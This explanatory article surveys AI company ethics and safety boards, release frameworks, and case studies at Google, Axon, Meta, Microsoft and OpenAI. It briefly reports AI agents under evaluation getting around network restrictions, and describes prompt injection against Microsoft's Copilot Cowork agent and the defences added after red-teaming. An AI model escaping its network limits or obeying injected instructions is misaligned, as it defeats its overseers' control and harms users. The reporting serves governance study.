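# Ethics and safety boards at AI companies, and the nonprofit bodies that set best practices

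## What ethics and safety boards are, and the choices that fix their power

An AI ethics board, or AI safety board, is a group of people whom an AI company asks to check whether its systems and plans are acceptable. Companies also call these groups councils, committees, panels or trusts, and "oversight body" is a useful general term for all of them. Some can only give advice, while others can delay a product or replace the company's directors. Universities and hospitals have long had similar committees to review research on human subjects.

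Some early attempts at ethics boards in technology companies went badly. Google shut down an outside council in 2019, one week after announcing it, and in 2022 nine of the eleven members resigned from the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment. The idea has still spread. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting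 by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is an example of self-governance, in which a company or an industry makes, applies and enforces its own rules.

### How a company decides to release a model

Most of these bodies exist to check decisions to release AI models to customers or the public. Large developers describe how they make these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

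Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated evaluations on a new model, looking for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can ask for deeper study if there is too little evidence. For a model over the threshold, staff also report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing or advise that the safeguards are insufficient.

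The panel cannot make the final decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, does that and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says the panel "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can go ahead without it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

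Executives therefore have the quickest way to stop a release, and they sometimes use it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

In an ordinary corporation, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. The directors can therefore overrule or dismiss the person who makes the release decision. Shareholders elect the directors and do not normally vote on individual products, but they also have informal influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from investors and a revolt by employees brought him back within four days (Stokel-Walker,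 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

Courts and regulators are further removed from the decision to release. A court can order a company to stop only after someone with the right to sue persuades a judge that the company is breaching a legal duty, which is hard to do between a test result and a launch date. A regulator can halt a release only where a law gives it the power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concluded that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

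A company can place an oversight body at any point along this chain, whether beside the executives, between the testers and the chief executive, inside the board, or above the board. Few have committed in writing to one inside or above the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published policies of twelve companies against criteria that draw on established risk management. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for explaining how they reach a go or no-go decision. Nine earned 10% or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board, and ten earned nothing for oversight by a body outside the board. The scores measure what companies have promised in public, and a company may do more or less in private.

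### Four forms, and the duties of directors

An advisory council can make recommendations, but the company may ignore them. In December 2025, OpenAI announced one such council, the Frontier Risk Council, to bring experienced cybersecurity practitioners into contact with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*).

An internal review committee is a group of employees who examine projects or models before a senior manager decides. One example is Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which recommends whether a project should proceed.

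A board committee is a group of a company's or nonprofit's directors with a defined task and legal powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

An outside trust is a separate legal entity whose trustees have rights over the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.

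Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for a particular party or purpose, limits how directors and trustees may use their powers. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. So a director who wants to hold back a profitable model on ethical grounds will usually need to argue that the delay serves the company's interests, for instance by avoiding lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

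A public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens that constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its directors must also weigh the interests of the people its activities affect. How far directors can go is debatable. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post about the company's governance, thought that a PBC's board could fire its chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose a lot, as long as it had weighed their interests through a reasonable process. If this opinion is right, the law lets directors put safety first but does not require them to. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue a PBC's directors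 for striking the balance badly.

The duty can also be narrower. OpenAI became a PBC in 2025, and its directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), called this the most important of twenty concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from the company. On paper, an OpenAI director cannot cite lost revenue as a reason to release a dangerous model.

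### Five design choices

Two bodies of the same form can differ greatly in power. Scholars group the decisions a company must make about its AI ethics board under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

A body's responsibilities can include advising leadership on research and commercial strategy, overseeing development and releases, interpreting the company's ethical principles, guarding against extreme risks and choosing directors. Advice on strategy can cover the largest questions, such as which investors to accept or whether to work with the military, but it works only if leaders want to listen. Overseeing releases involves the body at a decisive moment, but that may be too late, because a body that reviews only the release must rely on decisions already made. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially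 hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

The main legal choice is whether the body sits inside or outside the company. Insiders know whom to ask and hear about problems early, but management can dismiss them at will. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident monitor entry from August. An outside body with its own legal existence is harder to abolish and can hold the company to a contract. But it sees little beyond what the company chooses to send, and few companies will give up that much control.

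Membership covers who appoints the members, who can remove them, what they know and how much time they have. Boards of this kind have had between 5 and 22 members, most of them part-time. Two meetings a year may be enough to discuss principles, but not to question a safety test in detail. Appointments can end a board before it starts work, as happened at Google after staff protested against two of its choices. The power to remove members matters even more for independence, because if executives can drop a member who votes against them, the others will notice. A careful charter therefore allows removal for misconduct but never for how a member votes.

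A board's power also depends on procedural rules, such as how many members must attend, how large a majority a decision needs, and whether members can call an urgent meeting themselves. A body that only the chief executive can convene is no use in an emergency. Perhaps the most important rule is what happens when the body does nothing. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead if the Safety Advisory Group says nothing. At Anthropic, by contrast, if a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to the risk other developers already create, its own policy bars it from proceeding unless the board and the trust both explicitly approve the risk report.

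The body's power also depends on whether anyone can enforce its decisions. A company that breaks a contract with an outside board will typically owe compensation, but a court is unlikely to make it follow the board's ruling. Rights based on company law, through a special class of shares or a clause in the company's charter, are usually enforceable. A veto, the power to stop or delay a decision rather than just advise against it, is therefore worth much more when it rests on company law.

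Resources include money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its overseers year by year can punish them by cutting their budget. To avoid this, Meta paid several years of funding in advance into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software on which astronauts' lives depend.

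Information is harder for a board to get than money. Managers' reports tend to favour managers, and an outside member may not know which document to ask for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for internal auditors, employees who examine the company's controls and can give directors a view that does not come from the people who built the model. Seven of the twelve companies in the comparison of safety frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

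An overseer's power also depends on when it learns of a decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes Anthropic's executives as passing go or no-go decisions to the board and the trust before moving forward. Under the July 2026 policy, the executives ordinarily share their decision promptly after approving the risk report. An overseer who learns of a decision afterwards can still object, but has to get it reversed instead of preventing it.

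An oversight body can also call for an outside assessment, in which people the company does not employ examine its models or procedures. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential material. None of the twelve companies had promised that much freedom from interference when they were scored for the comparison.

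### One test result, three bodies

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A company plans to release a model in seven days. Its testers report that the model broke into a simulated water utility's control network in six of twenty attempts, which the previous model never managed. The chief executive believes a new filter solves the problem and wants to keep the release date, but nobody has tested the filter against determined users.

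Suppose the company has an advisory council of outside experts. The council has no right to the report, so it must wait for an executive to send it. By the third day the members have met by video call, and by the fourth they have recommended a month's delay to the chief executive, who thanks them and releases the model on schedule. The members can resign, and they can speak publicly if their confidentiality agreements allow it. Beyond that, they depend on journalists to report the dispute, employees to protest, and customers to care. Their advice works only by persuasion, but it may still be valuable, since an executive who had not understood the result might change course after reading it.

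If the same report goes to a board committee with a veto, the committee can block the release without anyone else's agreement. Its charter entitles it to every test report, and the company cannot release any model above a certain capability without its approval. The members question the testers on the second day and vote against the release on the third. But the committee still depends on the testers to have reported the result fully, and on managers to have classified the model as one that the charter covers. Engineers must then test the filter, because the committee cannot do so itself, and the other directors must resist rewriting the charter when a competitor launches first.

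A trust that elects a majority of the directors has more power but takes longer to use it. The trustees have no vote on the release. On the second day they can ask the directors to intervene, and directors elected by the trust have reason to listen. If the board orders a delay, the trust has succeeded without using its formal power. If the board refuses, the trustees can replace directors, but they have to find willing candidates, follow the notice rules and give the new directors time to understand the dispute. That could easily take longer than a week. Even then, the new directors must order the delay and the chief executive must obey. The trust has its main influence in earlier years, when it chooses directors who would take such a report seriously.

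It is generous to assume that all three bodies got the result on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Veto power would not have helped a board during those two months, because nobody knew there was anything to block.

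### Guidance, standards, certification and law

The hypothetical committee also needs a standard for what counts as a dangerous result. If the company writes that standard, the company can loosen it. OpenAI, for instance, has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It can do so only under certain conditions, which include acknowledging the adjustment publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

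A best-practice body, a nonprofit organisation that writes guidance or standards for companies to follow voluntarily, can provide an outside measure. Examples include the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, and the Partnership on AI, which includes civil society groups. In its own policy, Anthropic says that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that standards bodies and auditors could start doing so through voluntary arrangements.

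The documents that companies cite in this area differ in how binding they are, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains examples of each kind.

| Kind of rule | What it is | Who checks | If a company falls short | Example at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Advice on good practice | Usually no one | Criticism at most | AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, a US government agency |
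| Standard | Agreed requirements from a standards body | The company, or a customer who asks | It cannot honestly claim to conform | ISO 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Certification | An independent firm's finding that a company meets a standard | The certifying firm | It can lose the certificate | ISO 27001, on information security |
| Law | Binding rules from a public authority | Regulators and courts | Penalties or orders | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act |

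OpenAI describes its approach to AI risk as "informed by" ISO 42001, a phrase that commits it to very little. It also lists ISO 27001 certification among the checks on its security controls. Customers can learn something from that certificate about how the company protects its data, but it is no evidence that a model is safe to release.

The categories can also combine, as in co-regulation, where private bodies write or check the rules and a public authority backs them by law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fits this model, since companies sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

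Whether an oversight body matters depends on its powers, information and incentives, and its charter can show only part of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research finding that organisations often adopt impressive structures and then carry on as before. They regard a power to stop that no one has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They consider the number of decisions that changed after someone objected the most telling figure. They do not rely on the number of stops alone, because frequent stops may mean either vigilant overseers or careless engineers.

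## Outside boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Google, Axon and Meta have each asked a group of outsiders to judge some of their decisions. Google's council could only advise, and it closed before its first meeting. Axon's ethics board was also advisory, but it lasted four years and the company followed some of its recommendations. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on individual posts.

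### Google's advisory council

Google published AI principles in June 2018, and on 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help apply them. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of questions the council would consider. The eight members were to serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement gave them no vote on products and no right to see documents, and Google did not promise to respond to their advice.

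Most of the members were academics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Two other appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a startup that worked on drones and automation for defence and other industries, a sensitive subject at Google after staff protested against a Pentagon drone project in 2018. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). More than 2,000 employees signed it within days. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn.

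Google had wanted a range of perspectives, and a council drawn from one side of politics would have had legitimacy problems too. The employees thought that someone who opposed legal protections for trans people should not advise on whether AI systems treat people fairly. Google had chosen every member itself and had no independent person or agreed procedure to settle the dispute. Keeping James would have prolonged the staff revolt, and dropping her would have angered conservatives. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". It promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

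The episode is little evidence of whether a company listens to its advisers, because these advisers never gave any advice. It does show that employees can use publicity to force a quick reversal, but the decision reversed was the appointment of a council, and no Google product changed as a result.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software for storing evidence, mostly to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board to advise on new technology. The board did not approve or reject products, as its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) makes clear.

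At the time of that report, the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also agreed to operating principles under which it would discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, explain the data behind its algorithms and describe how people might misuse them.

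Members of Axon's ethics board signed confidentiality agreements covering products in development. They could speak freely about a product once Axon made it public, but they had to keep dropped ideas secret. So if the board talked Axon out of a bad product early enough, the public might never find out.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreements. About forty civil rights groups wrote to the new board in April 2018, arguing that it would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed communities. They also asked it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras.

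The board's early meetings were frustrating because Axon's presentations took up most of the time. Axon began sending material in advance, and it asked the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, to run the board's agenda and research. In June 2019 the members reported that Axon had never refused them information they asked for. They thought it essential to see products before design changes became too expensive.

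The board's first big subject was face recognition. It went through possible uses one at a time, asking what problem each would solve and how often that problem arose. Police might, for example, use body cameras to find people with outstanding warrants. This might help them catch violent fugitives, but the board noted that most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences. A camera that recognised everyone with a warrant could lead to a great many stops with little benefit to public safety.

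The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It would at least have to become far more accurate and perform equally well across races, ethnicities and genders before anyone deployed it. The board also said that no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open, democratic process. It left open whether face recognition could ever be justified, so it did not go as far as the civil rights groups had asked.

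Axon accepted the advice on the day the report came out, according to Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Complex quoted Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

### The Taser drone and the resignations

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), who had since left the board, wrote in *Axon's Project ION* that the members spent more than a year on it. The board decided to evaluate only the use it found most persuasive, which was stopping an armed person who is beyond a Taser's 25-foot range. Police may shoot in that situation, and a flying Taser might save the person's life.

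The members first designed the safest trial they could. A human would have to decide on every use of the weapon, and a supervisor would have to unlock it. Police would need permission from their local legislature and would publish a report on each incident. The board then voted eight to four to recommend that Axon not run the trial, even with these safeguards.

Both sides took the possible benefit seriously. The four who voted in favour pointed out that American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a small trial. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in real police departments. The United States has about 18,000 departments, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. If the trial succeeded, Axon might sell the weapon to departments much less careful than those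 in the trial.

Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Smith announced on Twitter that Axon was "officially beginning development" of a remotely operated drone to stop school shootings. A gunman had recently killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fortune (2022) described a concept video in which the drones sat in school ceilings inside cases resembling smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would launch one when a teacher pressed a panic button. The plan also relied on networks of cameras inside schools, although the board had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

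On 6 June, nine of the board's twelve members resigned together. Their letter, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), carries nine names and gives the vote on the trial as 8–4, which implies a board of twelve. Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* counts eight resignations, those of the former chair, Barry Friedman, and seven others. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports nine resignations from a board of thirteen. Other accounts say nine of eleven, probably based on the board's size in 2019.

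There is similar confusion about what Axon had asked the board beforehand. According to the resignation statement, the members had advised on a narrow trial by police, and Axon then announced "a very different use case" without the consultation it had promised. Friedman and colleagues add that the board had briefly discussed use in schools but never evaluated the idea, and that Axon never asked it to. Axon told the members of its plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. The board therefore never had the chance to vote on school drones, though it had rejected a much more cautious version of the same weapon.

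Only eight members had voted against the trial, but nine resigned, so at least one person who had been willing to let police test a Taser drone resigned after the announcement. This suggests that the school plan and the broken promise to consult contributed to the resignations, along with objections to arming drones in principle.

### What Axon did next

Axon paused the drone project after the resignations, and the board disbanded. Three months later the company introduced a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent and offers a year-end report for 2023, but the council sees only a limited number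 of early-stage products each year.

The resignations delayed the Taser drone project, but Axon kept pursuing drones. In 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, as The Record reported, and Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use. By then Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, and it described the idea as at an early stage.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. The around fifty officers who took part would not learn of any matches during the test, because staff would analyse the results later at the station. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that the technology had become much more accurate, called the trial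 research rather than a launch, and promised that a human would review every match. Smith mentioned insights from the new advisory council but did not say what it had advised.

Axon had qualified its commitment with the words "at this time", and it had lasted about six years when the trial began. The trial does not clearly meet the 2019 conditions. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the project on the day it was announced, which left no time for an outside review first. Friedman called on Axon to publish its own evaluations and objected that police and a vendor had gone ahead without enough public debate.

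### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has firmer powers than Axon's, but over a much narrower subject. It reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no say over the release of Meta's AI models, so it deals with AI mainly through the fake images and videos that people post.

Meta put $130 million into the board's trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust funds a separate company, which hires the staff and contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the board's members. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how the member decides cases. Meta still decides whether to add more money when the trust's funds run low.

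Cases begin when a user has exhausted Meta's own appeals process or when Meta refers a difficult question. A panel usually considers the case and drafts a decision for the full board to approve. Meta must carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. It should also treat identical posts in a similar context the same way where it can. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly, normally within sixty days, but it can reject them.

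A 2023 case shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding rulings and its recommendations. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had posted a video threatening political opponents with violence, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but this was not binding and Meta refused, so he could still use them to reach a wide audience.

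The board's non-binding advice has sometimes had wider effects than its rulings. In February 2024 the board considered a video of President Joe Biden, edited to make it look as though he had touched an adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was edited without AI and showed an action, so the board agreed that Meta could leave it up. But it called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling misleading media instead of relying so much on removal. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made content.

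Other AI cases have been about enforcement. In July 2024 the board examined two sexually explicit AI images resembling female public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had removed the image of the American but left the other up until the board took the case, even though a user had reported it. In June 2025 the board ordered the removal of a deepfake in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to promote an online game. It also criticised Meta for making it too hard for ordinary reviewers to act against such fraud.

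In January 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board can order Meta to restore or delete individual posts, but it had no power to block these changes. In a set of decisions that April, it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and without public evidence that the company had studied the risks to human rights, and asked Meta to assess those risks.

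In January 2026 the board took its first case on permanently banning an account. Meta had also asked for its advice on expanding user-written notes beyond the United States. These questions are broader than whether one post should stay up, though Meta can decline the board's policy advice.

The board decides very few cases compared with the number of appeals it receives. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions. By the end of 2025 it had decided roughly 200 cases and made more than 300 recommendations. The board counted about three-quarters of the recommendations as implemented or in progress.

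### Are the boards only public relations?

Critics often accuse corporate ethics boards of "ethics washing", which means helping a company look responsible without changing what it does. Critics have made a version of this charge against Meta's board, arguing that it avoids the most controversial questions and measures its success poorly. If the strongest form of the charge is right, a company would never give up anything it wants because of such a board.

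The usual counterexample is Axon's decision in 2019 to hold back face matching, though Axon might have done so without its board. It had told the board that none of its employees was working on putting face matching into a product, so the promise required little change at the time. Civil liberties groups were also campaigning against police use of the technology, and other large companies soon backed away from it.

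The members who resigned in 2022 wrote that their influence had also led Axon to withdraw a new software tool for collecting data from social media. This less famous decision is better evidence of the board's influence, because withdrawing a tool is a bigger sacrifice than promising not to build one. The members had an interest in showing that their work had mattered, but they were explaining why they had lost faith in Axon and had no reason to flatter it.

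Meta's adoption record also counts against the strong form of the charge, since a company that wanted only publicity would hardly need to act on so many recommendations. Still, the three-quarters figure is a poor measure of the board's power. It counts a small change in how Meta explains its rules the same as a new policy on AI-made media, and it includes work still under way. It also leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought advice, such as the changes of January 2025. A more useful figure would be how often Meta adopted recommendations that lost it money or users.

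Advisory boards can change what companies do, and this seems easiest when the company is undecided or would give up little. Axon and Meta each bypassed their board on a decision the chief executive badly wanted to make. The charge of ethics washing fits those two decisions fairly well, but it is too sweeping for the boards' everyday work.

### What resignation achieves

When a company ignores its advisers on something important, they can stay and keep arguing, or resign and say why. Axon's advisers pleaded with the company in private before the announcement, without success. They then resigned publicly, which led Axon to pause the drone project within days. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, later cited the episode in a proposal that Axon stop developing the drones.

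The former members also published their analysis of Project ION in January 2023, including the safeguards they had designed. Their confidentiality agreements still applied, so they could discuss only what Axon had already made public. Smith had revealed so much that they could still discuss the project at length, but advisers who resign over a secret project might be able to say very little.

By leaving, the board's members gave up what they had valued as "an unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were considering. Axon replaced the board with a council that was led by an executive and reviewed fewer products. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman had to criticise the trial from outside, with no right to see the company's test results.

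The threat of resignation may also restrain a company for years, since executives want to avoid the headlines, but it is hard to use again once members have carried it out. The members who care most about an issue tend to leave first, and the company can then choose more agreeable replacements. It therefore makes sense for advisers to agree in advance on what would make them resign, and to tell the company. Axon's written promise to consult its board partly served this purpose, because it gave the members a clear breach to point to.

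Even when resigning from a board changes a company's plans, it doesn't stop that company's competitors. The majority on Axon's drone board had worried that other firms would enter the market with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that schools in three states would have drones from another supplier in the coming academic year. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among the nine to resign, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" for ethics.

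## Internal review boards at Microsoft and Google DeepMind

AI companies have their own employees review most products, without a board of outsiders. Typically, the people building a product answer questions about what it does and who will use it, and the project goes to a specialist team if they give certain answers. The reviewers look at test results and ask for changes, but a senior manager can overrule them. The company decides what to publish about its reviews, and usually publishes very little about any single case.

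Microsoft and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have both used internal boards to review their AI work for years. Microsoft also set up a joint board with OpenAI, whose models it uses in its products.

### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft created its Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee in 2017. Members from research, engineering, law and other parts of the company advised senior executives on difficult questions. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of its advice.

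In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent office that writes the company's internal rules for AI and reviews individual cases. The main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, sets out how product teams should identify, measure and reduce risks. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company rewrote the standard over the past year, with separate requirements for models, the platforms customers build on and finished applications. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version.

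A Responsible AI Council sits above the office and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council, and its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board of directors' committee on environmental, social and public policy. Microsoft does not list the Aether committee among these levels of governance, so Aether's current role is unclear.

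In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but it kept its Office of Responsible AI.

### How a sensitive-uses review works

The office's best-known procedure is the sensitive-uses review. A project needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets health care first might do
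- cause serious physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, for instance through cameras in public places that discourage people from protesting

The test covers misuse as well as intended use, so a team cannot avoid review by saying its purpose is harmless.

Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, almost a quarter of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the cases that year involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or similar features. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft was building for a particular customer, often in health care or finance.

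In a broader process for generative AI, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an internal tool uses the answers to send them the relevant requirements. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through this process in the same year, or about ten every working day. At that rate, experts cannot examine each one in depth. A team that answers the questions carelessly may also get the wrong requirements, though Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

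Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and manage calendars inside a company's Microsoft account. It needed a sensitive-uses review because it acts on the user's behalf. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They were particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to trick the agent into obeying them. Cowork now treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected attacks. It also asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

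The team that built Cowork also tested how well it resisted these attacks. Microsoft reports that resistance was higher but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how well users are protected.

The review of Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records and wearable data, dealt with the problem of users leaving out relevant details. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, which could make a blood clot more likely. The product team therefore designed the system to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before Microsoft opened it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

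Both reviews seem to have improved the product, but neither stopped a launch. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft has used the process to turn projects down. In 2019, Smith described one refusal, to a California police force that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan everyone they stopped. Microsoft refused because it expected the technology to make more mistakes with women and minorities, leading police to hold innocent people for questioning.

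It is hard to know how often this happens because the published totals count cases submitted, without dividing them into approvals, changes and refusals. The totals also do not show how many decisions changed after someone objected, which Rosenbacke and colleagues considered the most informative figure.

In a filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Microsoft's own staff and executives would decide whether a risk had reached that point.

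### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could be the first to release a new model. In 2021 the two companies agreed to review models jointly through a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had set capability thresholds above which a model would need a review before its first release. The board was supposed to look at what the model could do and whether the planned safeguards were good enough. The models it reviewed included GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

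However, Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, described the test in May 2026 as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

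The New York Times reported the allegation in June 2024, after another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke to the paper. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. He later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them afterwards.

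The two accounts now agree on the main point, that the test came before the review. Microsoft says in its defence that the tests were small and the board found nothing wrong with them. That is a reasonable argument that users in India faced little danger, and Campbell largely accepted it. But the board could not have known the model was safe enough until it had reviewed it. A late review also puts reviewers in an awkward position, because rejecting the model would mean telling a powerful partner to withdraw something already in use.

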